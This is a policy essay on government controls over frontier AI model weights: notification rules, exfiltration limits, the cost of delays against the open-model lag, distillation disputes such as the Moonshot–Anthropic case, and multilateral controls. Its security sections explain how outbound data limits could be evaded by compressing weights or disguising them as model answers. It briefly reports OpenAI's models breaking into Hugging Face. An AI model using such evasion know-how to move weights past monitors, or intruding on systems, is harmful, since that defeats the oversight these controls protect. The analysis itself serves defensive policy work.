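Officials can freeze a sale only if they know about it, and Britain could require notice of sales of frontier weights without a new act of Parliament. The *National Security and Investment Act 2021* lets ministers issue regulations that extend mandatory notification from company shares to specified kinds of assets. If they specified frontier weights, buyers and licensees would have to seek approval, and a transfer of rights without it would be void. Voiding the transfer would not delete a file the buyer already had, but the rule would at least give officials notice while the laboratory still had the only copy.

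According to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *The National Security and Investment Act*, parties can notify British officials before the contract is final, once they have signed heads of terms (an outline of the deal's main points). Officials can also speed up a review if a company's financial distress makes it urgent, which would matter to an administrator selling a bankrupt laboratory's weights.

Laboratories also need to know in advance which models a freeze would cover. The American executive order lets a developer ask whether a model still under development is covered, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides. Because the thresholds are still secret, a confidential register would be more useful. It could record each covered model, where its copies are and who can authorize a transfer, without publishing the test for inclusion.

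Each entry should also name someone who can stop a transfer and whom officials can reach at any hour. The June letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. If a letter about weights arrived then and went unread until 9 a.m. on Monday, a connection of 1 gigabit per second could send about 28 terabytes in the meantime.

Logs of every access to the weights let investigators find out whether the laboratory obeyed the freeze and how many copies exist. They have to be stored where the people they record cannot edit them. Logs do not stop a transfer, but requiring two people to approve each access can, if one of them refuses. Two-person approval works well against a rogue employee or a thief with one stolen password. It gives little protection if the laboratory itself decides to disobey, because its managers can choose both approvers. A government then has to rely on penalties or make one of the approvers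 independent of the laboratory.

### Limiting outgoing data

A laboratory can slow copying by limiting how much data leaves the servers that hold the weights. To make a one-terabyte transfer take 30 days, the limit has to be

1,000 gigabytes ÷ 30 days ≈ 33 gigabytes per day

or about 390 kilobytes per second. A leak at that rate would give officials a month to notice it. The security conditions in BIS's abandoned 2025 rule aimed at six months, so they were about six times stricter.

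The limit gives less protection if a thief compresses the file first. Storing each weight in half a byte instead of one byte cuts the transfer to 15 days. The limit protects larger models better, because ten terabytes would take 300 days at the same rate.

Outgoing traffic is difficult to limit because a laboratory's product is itself outgoing data. Suppose its answers to customers add up to one terabyte of text a day. A limit of 33 gigabytes a day on all traffic would shut down the service. A limit 10 percent above normal traffic would leave 100 gigabytes a day unused, enough to carry out the weights in ten days. A better approach is to send answers through a separate, monitored channel and apply the low limit to everything else. A thief would then have to disguise the weights as answers, and customers would soon complain if stolen data replaced many of the real ones.

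Laboratories also move weights between their own data centers, and a 30-day limit would make each legitimate copy take a month. They therefore need an approved fast route. That route becomes the obvious target for an attacker or a disobedient manager, so two-person approval and logs matter most there.

Anthropic has published some evidence that such limits are feasible. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had introduced preliminary limits on outgoing data. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* (ASL-3 is the third of its AI safety levels) explains that the size of the weights helps the defender, because a large transfer stands out and security systems can block it. The company expected eventually to set the limits low enough to make undetected theft very difficult, even for an attacker who had broken deep into its systems, but it did not claim to have done so yet.

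The same announcement describes more than 100 security controls, including two-person authorization for access to weights and a rule that staff computers may run only approved programs. It gives no cost for the limits on outgoing data, but it reports that setting them up forced the company to work out how data left its internal systems, which improved its ability to detect attacks.

These measures mainly address sophisticated attackers who do not work for a government. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, an essay on the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), quotes a version of the policy that excludes "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" from the scope of this security level. The essay argues that Anthropic probably fails to meet even this narrower standard, though outsiders cannot judge this well without an independent audit. Excluding these insiders leaves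 a serious gap in a freeze, because a foreign government blocked from buying the weights might recruit an employee instead.

### What a delay costs

A delay uses up part of the time in which a closed model is better than any model a customer can download. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many tests. With a four-month lead, a 30-day hold uses up about a quarter of it, and a 105-day investment review uses up nearly nine-tenths.

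Epoch's later estimates cover narrower abilities and show longer gaps. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its research on the subject, includes an October 2026 estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap in hacking and other cyber abilities. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a gap of four to seven months in these abilities, down from six to ten months for earlier models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measured overall ability with a different index and put the Chinese model GLM-5.2 at 3.4 months behind the first closed model to reach its score.

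| Estimate | Lag | Share used by 30 days | Share used by 105 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, overall, October 2025 | 3 months | 33% | More than all of it |
| Epoch AI, overall, May 2026 | 4 months | 25% | 86% |
| yaroslavvb, overall, June 2026 | 3.4 months | 29% | All of it |
| AISI, cyber, July 2026 | 4–7 months | 14–25% | 49–86% |
| Epoch AI, cyber, October 2026 | 6–7 months | 14–16% | 49–58% |

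These shares are rough, partly because the indexes have wide margins of error. Epoch scores the open model Kimi K2.6 at 151.6 and the closed GPT-5.5, released three days later, at 158.2, but the ranges around the two scores overlap. *How far behind are open models?* identifies a possible bias in comparing the first closed and first open models to pass a given score. The first model to pass is often one that got lucky on the test, and closed models get more chances to be lucky because testers usually run more of them. The essay also points out that such a gap describes the past. Knowing that an open model took four months to match an older closed one does not show how long the next open model will take to match today's.

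The calculation also assumes that delaying a transfer stops all use of the model. In the hypothetical sale, the laboratory can keep selling hosted access during the delay, and only the foreign buyer has to wait. A model's lead over closed competitors probably affects the sale price more than its lead over open ones, and it may be shorter. If the weights lose half their value every six months, a review that moves delivery from day 60 to day 105 costs about $310 million of the $2 billion price.

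The lag also limits what the state gains from a long hold. Once an open model matches the frozen one, the buyer can download an equivalent. Epoch's overall estimate implies that a general six-month hold would achieve little after the fourth month, though a hold aimed at hacking ability might remain useful for all six.

How much a month of delay helps the public depends on how defenders use it. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The developers had published these fixes but had not yet delivered them to users. If software companies can't find flaws, fix them and deliver the fixes before a hold ends, many users will still be exposed.

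### Expiry and renewal

Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the White House cut the proposed review window from 90 days to 30 after officials worried about American competitiveness. If the lead is four months, as Epoch estimates, the shorter window reduced the share of it at risk from about three-quarters to a quarter.

A short period should also end automatically. The June order against Anthropic had no end date and stopped after 18 days only because Commerce chose to lift it. If a control has a fixed expiry date, officials must finish their work or justify an extension. Buyers and lenders can plan around the date, and a laboratory has less reason to make unrelated concessions to get the control lifted. Automatic expiry also protects companies when officials do nothing, a real danger when a small testing office has several models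 to examine.

One reason to allow renewal is that the government can compensate a laboratory for the money lost to an unnecessary hold, but nobody can reliably recall weights released by mistake. Another is that tests may reveal a problem on day 28 that takes two weeks to understand. If the laboratory controls the servers, it could use up the period by answering questions slowly, so the period should pause while officials wait for its answers, as it does in American export licensing.

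A second 30-day hold on the hypothetical sale would cost about another $190 million if the file was ready for delivery. The hold would be worthwhile if it had at least a 1 percent chance of preventing $20 billion of damage. Officials can rarely estimate these numbers well, but they can say what they expect to learn in the extra month. A reasonable rule would allow one 30-day renewal if a more senior official gave written reasons based on evidence that was not available at the start.

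The law must also specify what happens if the last period ends without a decision. Allowing delivery without conditions would let a laboratory benefit because the agency was overworked, while continuing the ban would make the deadline meaningless. A compromise would let the sale go ahead under security conditions that officials set at the beginning, such as a limit on outgoing data at the buyer's data center.

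## Publication, distillation and development abroad

A control that takes effect before delivery can stop a buyer from receiving a particular model's weights. The buyer may still obtain a comparable model by downloading published weights, training on the controlled model's outputs, or acquiring one from a developer in another country.

### After publication

Once a developer publishes weights, it cannot find or delete the copies that other people have made. Taking the file off the original website stops only new downloads from that site. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites research from May showing that people can quickly remove an open-weight model's safeguards. A company that hosts its own model can add a new filter when it learns of a bypass, as Anthropic did in June, but the publisher of an open model cannot make anyone install one.

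*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that the American rule of 2025 left most open-source development uncontrolled because it exempted published weights. How much such an exemption rewards publishing depends on what the developer gives up. The laboratory in the invented sale would lose $2 billion by publishing, because no buyer would pay that for weights it could download for free. Chinese developers often have less to lose. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Uren quotes a director at Z.ai, also called Zhipu, as saying that the company had to be open for people to use its models.

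Without the exemption, officials would have to license publication. An article in Just Security objects that developers would then have to check who their users were, which would destroy open access and do little about domestic misuse. A writer in Tech Policy Press proposes instead that every developer be required to reduce serious risks to an acceptable level, whether or not it publishes its weights, and that government reviews include open models. That proposal has the right timing, because refusing permission to publish is effective only before anyone has downloaded the weights.

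### Where controls can still act on open models

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work at certain chokepoints, which Dog Shirt Daily's *Off to Cause a Kerfuffle* summarizes as the supply of computing power and the services that help users customize models. Controls on the weights themselves face legal and practical obstacles. Khawam expects open models to remain widely available whatever the US government does, and wants officials to learn, before the next crisis, what their existing tools can do.

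Computing power is a chokepoint because a large open model is free to download but expensive to run. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, needs far more memory than a single AI chip has, so most users must rent many chips or pay a company to run the model for them. A government could require those companies to check their customers and watch for attacks. ICLE, a law and economics center, also favors focusing on cloud services, identity checks and monitoring over denying access to chips. These measures would not reach a host in an uncooperative country or an intelligence service with its own machines, and they would do little about models small enough to run on one computer.

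### The case against restricting open models

Opponents of restrictions argue that they mainly change whose models people use. *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, in the National Law Review, reports that Alibaba's Qwen models have been downloaded more than one billion times and form the base of roughly 40 percent of new derivative models on Hugging Face. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* says developers choose Chinese models partly because American laboratories publish theirs irregularly. It proposes giving laboratories some protection from antitrust law so they can cooperate on security, if they agree to publish capable models on a predictable schedule after independent risk tests.

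In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, opposed export controls on open models, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). A year later, after administration officials threatened Chinese developers with sanctions, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations warned against broad restrictions, according to an article in Lawfare. They argued that open models "strengthen competition", as quoted by the Atlantic Council. Nvidia has a financial interest in the issue because it sells chips to companies that run their own models.

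The best evidence for defensive use comes from Hugging Face, after OpenAI's models broke into it in July. Its staff first tried to analyze the attack with closed frontier models, but the models' safeguards blocked them because the providers could not tell an investigator from an attacker. They then ran Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 on their own hardware to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. Uren reports the company's estimate that this took hours instead of days, and no sensitive data left its systems. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for a mix of open and closed models so that such tools can spread.

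The case shows that defenders need a capable model they can use without being blocked by a provider's filters. It does not show that the model must be public, because a laboratory could give vetted defenders a version with fewer safeguards, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. With such a version, Hugging Face would still have had to send its data to the provider, unless the provider also supplied the weights.

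### How distillation passes on capability

In distillation, a developer collects answers from a stronger model, called the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, to imitate them. This requires only the teacher's answers. With enough examples, the student can learn general methods that also work on new questions. The student's weights are not a copy of the teacher's, so a license requirement for the teacher's weights does not apply to them.

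The student model still gets its basic abilities from pretraining, the long first stage that uses most of the computing power. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says limits on distillation mainly affect post-training, the later stage that refines how a model performs particular tasks. Those limits could therefore slow updates between major releases, while a chip shortage would do more to delay the major releases themselves.

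Blocking distillation is difficult because each request can look ordinary. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fake accounts, according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could also reach. Anthropic already barred users in China, so a government ban on Chinese access would have had the same problem with fake accounts.

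The June order may have been meant to address this danger. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distill it. The report relied on a single source, and Anthropic said the government had never raised the issue.

### The Moonshot dispute

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Six days later, Kratsios said the US government had information that the company had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. He alleged that Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between several ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. He also said the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used such chips in Thailand, probably for training.

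Kratsios's post did not show its evidence for these claims, but outsiders offered some. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that users shared a screenshot in which K3 called itself Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, found that K3 did so in a significant share of its answers. This suggests that K3's training data included text from Claude, but that text may not have come from Fable, because earlier Claude models also call themselves Claude and their answers appear on public websites.

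Fable may have been released too late to contribute much to K3. It was on sale for about three days in June and then for 15 days before Moonshot announced K3. A pseudonymous commentator quoted in NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* claimed, also without proof, that Moonshot was already testing K3 internally in April or May. If so, Fable could have contributed only to late refinements.

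Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. Some Americans also doubted that distillation explained the gains. Uren cites Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, whose opinion carries some weight because OpenAI has complained of distillation. TechCentral's *Beijing warns of retaliation over US threats to Chinese AI firms* reports that China's commerce ministry accused Washington of "AI hegemonism" and threatened countermeasures.

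Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations were "on the table". A listing could severely limit Moonshot's access to American chips, software and cloud services, but it would not recall weights that Moonshot had already published. In July, Uren thought the administration seemed certain to list some Chinese companies, but no sanctions on Moonshot had become public by early December.

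American laboratories continued to tighten their own defenses against distillation. In September Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, which it attributed to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, citing unnamed people familiar with the companies, reports that these defenses had slowed Moonshot and Z.ai. It adds that Moonshot had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead. One laboratory's defenses may therefore shift distillation to its competitors' models.

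### How much distillation carries over

The US government said in an April diplomatic cable that distilled models can match the originals on selected tests but "do not replicate the full performance of the original system". No known public measurement supports this claim. K3's test results cannot confirm or refute it, because outsiders do not know what Moonshot trained the model on.

The delays that followed the crackdown suggest that distillation matters, but they do not show how much. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November. It missed that date partly because of better safeguards against distillation, and the new American limits on rented chips could push the release into 2027. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it says matches models three or four times its size. If that claim holds up, the company found another way to improve.

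A direct test would train two copies of the same pretrained model, one on a teacher model's answers and the other on an equal amount of data from elsewhere, then give both unfamiliar tasks. The difference in their scores would measure what the teacher's answers added. Repeating the test by subject would show whether hacking skill transfers as readily as, for example, coding style.

### What users could get elsewhere in June

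Several Chinese models remained available during the June shutdown. In the table, only the Kimi K2.7 result comes from a company with a direct interest in the order.

| Chinese model | Available during the shutdown? | Result | Who tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Yes | About eight months behind the frontier in May | CAISI, the US government's testing center |
| GLM-5.2 | Yes, from mid-June | Comparable overall to Claude Opus 4.6, released about six months earlier | CAISI |
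| Kimi K2.7 | Yes | Could find the software flaws in Amazon's report on Fable | Anthropic |
| Kimi K3 | No, announced July 16 | First, second and third on three independent rankings | Outside evaluators |

A foreign company that lost access to Fable could therefore switch to a good model for much of its ordinary work, and download GLM-5.2 within days of the order. Other American models also stayed on sale. No independent result shows that a foreign model matched Mythos 5 at hacking in June. Anthropic's test covered only the flaws Amazon had reported.

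K3 came out too late to count as a substitute during the shutdown, but it shows how soon a substitute could appear. It ranked first on a coding leaderboard, second on the Vals AI index and third on the Artificial Analysis index. Moonshot itself said the model trailed the most powerful closed models.

### How others responded to the order

At the G7 summit in June, French President Emmanuel Macron warned that if the United States "from one day to the next can turn ...", it would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that build on their models. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were present. RUSI saw the order as part of a shift in which decisions about who may use frontier models are made by national security officials instead of through open politics.

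Chinese laboratories kept releasing models. Investors sold American technology shares after K3's announcement, according to Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic*, and Moonshot had to stop accepting new users for a time because it lacked computing power. K3 cost several times less to use than its American rivals, so this demand may not have been due to the June order. There are no public figures on how many customers left American providers because of the shutdown.

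A writer in Tech Policy Press argues that broad, unpredictable controls encourage allies to build their own alternatives. Building them would take years, so the absence of a French or Japanese equivalent of Fable by December is only weak evidence that Macron's warning was wrong.

### Time gained and trust lost

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, argues that controls delay rivals, raise their costs and give the United States time to deploy its own systems first (FDD, 2025). Recent reports from China support this argument in the case of computing power. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to chips abroad.

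Critics reply that developers adapt to controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points to DeepSeek, which built competitive models with limited hardware by making them more efficient. Chan expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term, but says China's industry could become less vulnerable as it moves to domestic chips. An article in Just Security says that controls may gain time but probably cannot determine who leads in AI.

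Most of this evidence concerns chips, which, unlike weights, a company cannot download. Blocking a transfer of weights gains the time between when a hostile user would have obtained the controlled model and when it can get an equivalent. Suppose the invented sale went ahead, with delivery two months after signing. A foreign hacking unit stole the file from the buyer three months after delivery, and an open model matched it six months after signing. Blocking the sale would have gained one month, because the hackers would have had the model in month five. If the buyer had been a front for the hackers, blocking the sale would have gained four months, because they would have had the model on delivery.

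The harm an order does also depends on what it blocks. The June order cut off paying customers, British government testers and defenders around the world to guard against a smaller number of dangerous users. An order blocking one sale of weights would affect one buyer, who could still use the model through the laboratory's servers. The loss of trust should be much smaller, and the benefit could be larger because the laboratory cannot disable weights it has delivered. On present evidence, a narrow control on closed weights is easier to justify than a broad control on hosted access.

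Better evidence could change that judgment. Independent testers could record when models from other countries first complete specific dangerous tasks, since a model that ranks close to the leaders overall may still be far behind in hacking. Software companies could report how many serious flaws they fixed during a delay. Contract renewals would show whether foreign customers of Anthropic left faster than similar customers of providers that received no order. If substitutes arrived within weeks and defenders fixed little in that time, the critics would have the better case.

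Moonshot and Z.ai may soon provide a partial test of chip controls. According to the consultant Paul Triolo, cited by VOA, Moonshot relies more on Nvidia chips abroad, while Z.ai has worked with Huawei on Chinese chips. If Moonshot's next model comes out much later than Z.ai's, access to foreign chips probably explains much of the difference. The comparison will be imperfect because both companies also face stronger safeguards against distillation.

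### Controls agreed among several states

An agreement among states delays the spread of a capability only until a developer outside the agreement releases a similar model. Suppose an American laboratory has a new model, a Chinese one will release an equivalent in six months, and a French one will do so in nine. If only the United States restricts its model, the delay is six months. It is still six months if France joins, but nine if China joins instead. An agreement among American allies would therefore do little about open models as long as the leading ones are Chinese.

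Beijing may have reasons to limit open releases. Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* describes officials weighing competitiveness against security and control, even as President Xi reaffirmed his support for open-source AI. China's October draft would give the state more say over open releases. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is not stopping them now but is making clear that it could. Chinese limits might help American officials contain dangerous models, but they would also cut off foreign companies that chose Chinese models to avoid depending on Washington.

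Allies matter more for other routes. Moonshot has looked for computing power in Europe, where governments could require data centers to check who is training models. Allied governments could agree to exempt one another's vetted companies and testers from emergency orders, which would address part of Macron's complaint. Cooperation among laboratories may do more than a treaty to prevent distillation. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began sharing information in April about attempts to copy their models, but Moonshot's reported turn to Google and Meta suggests that their defenses still have gaps.
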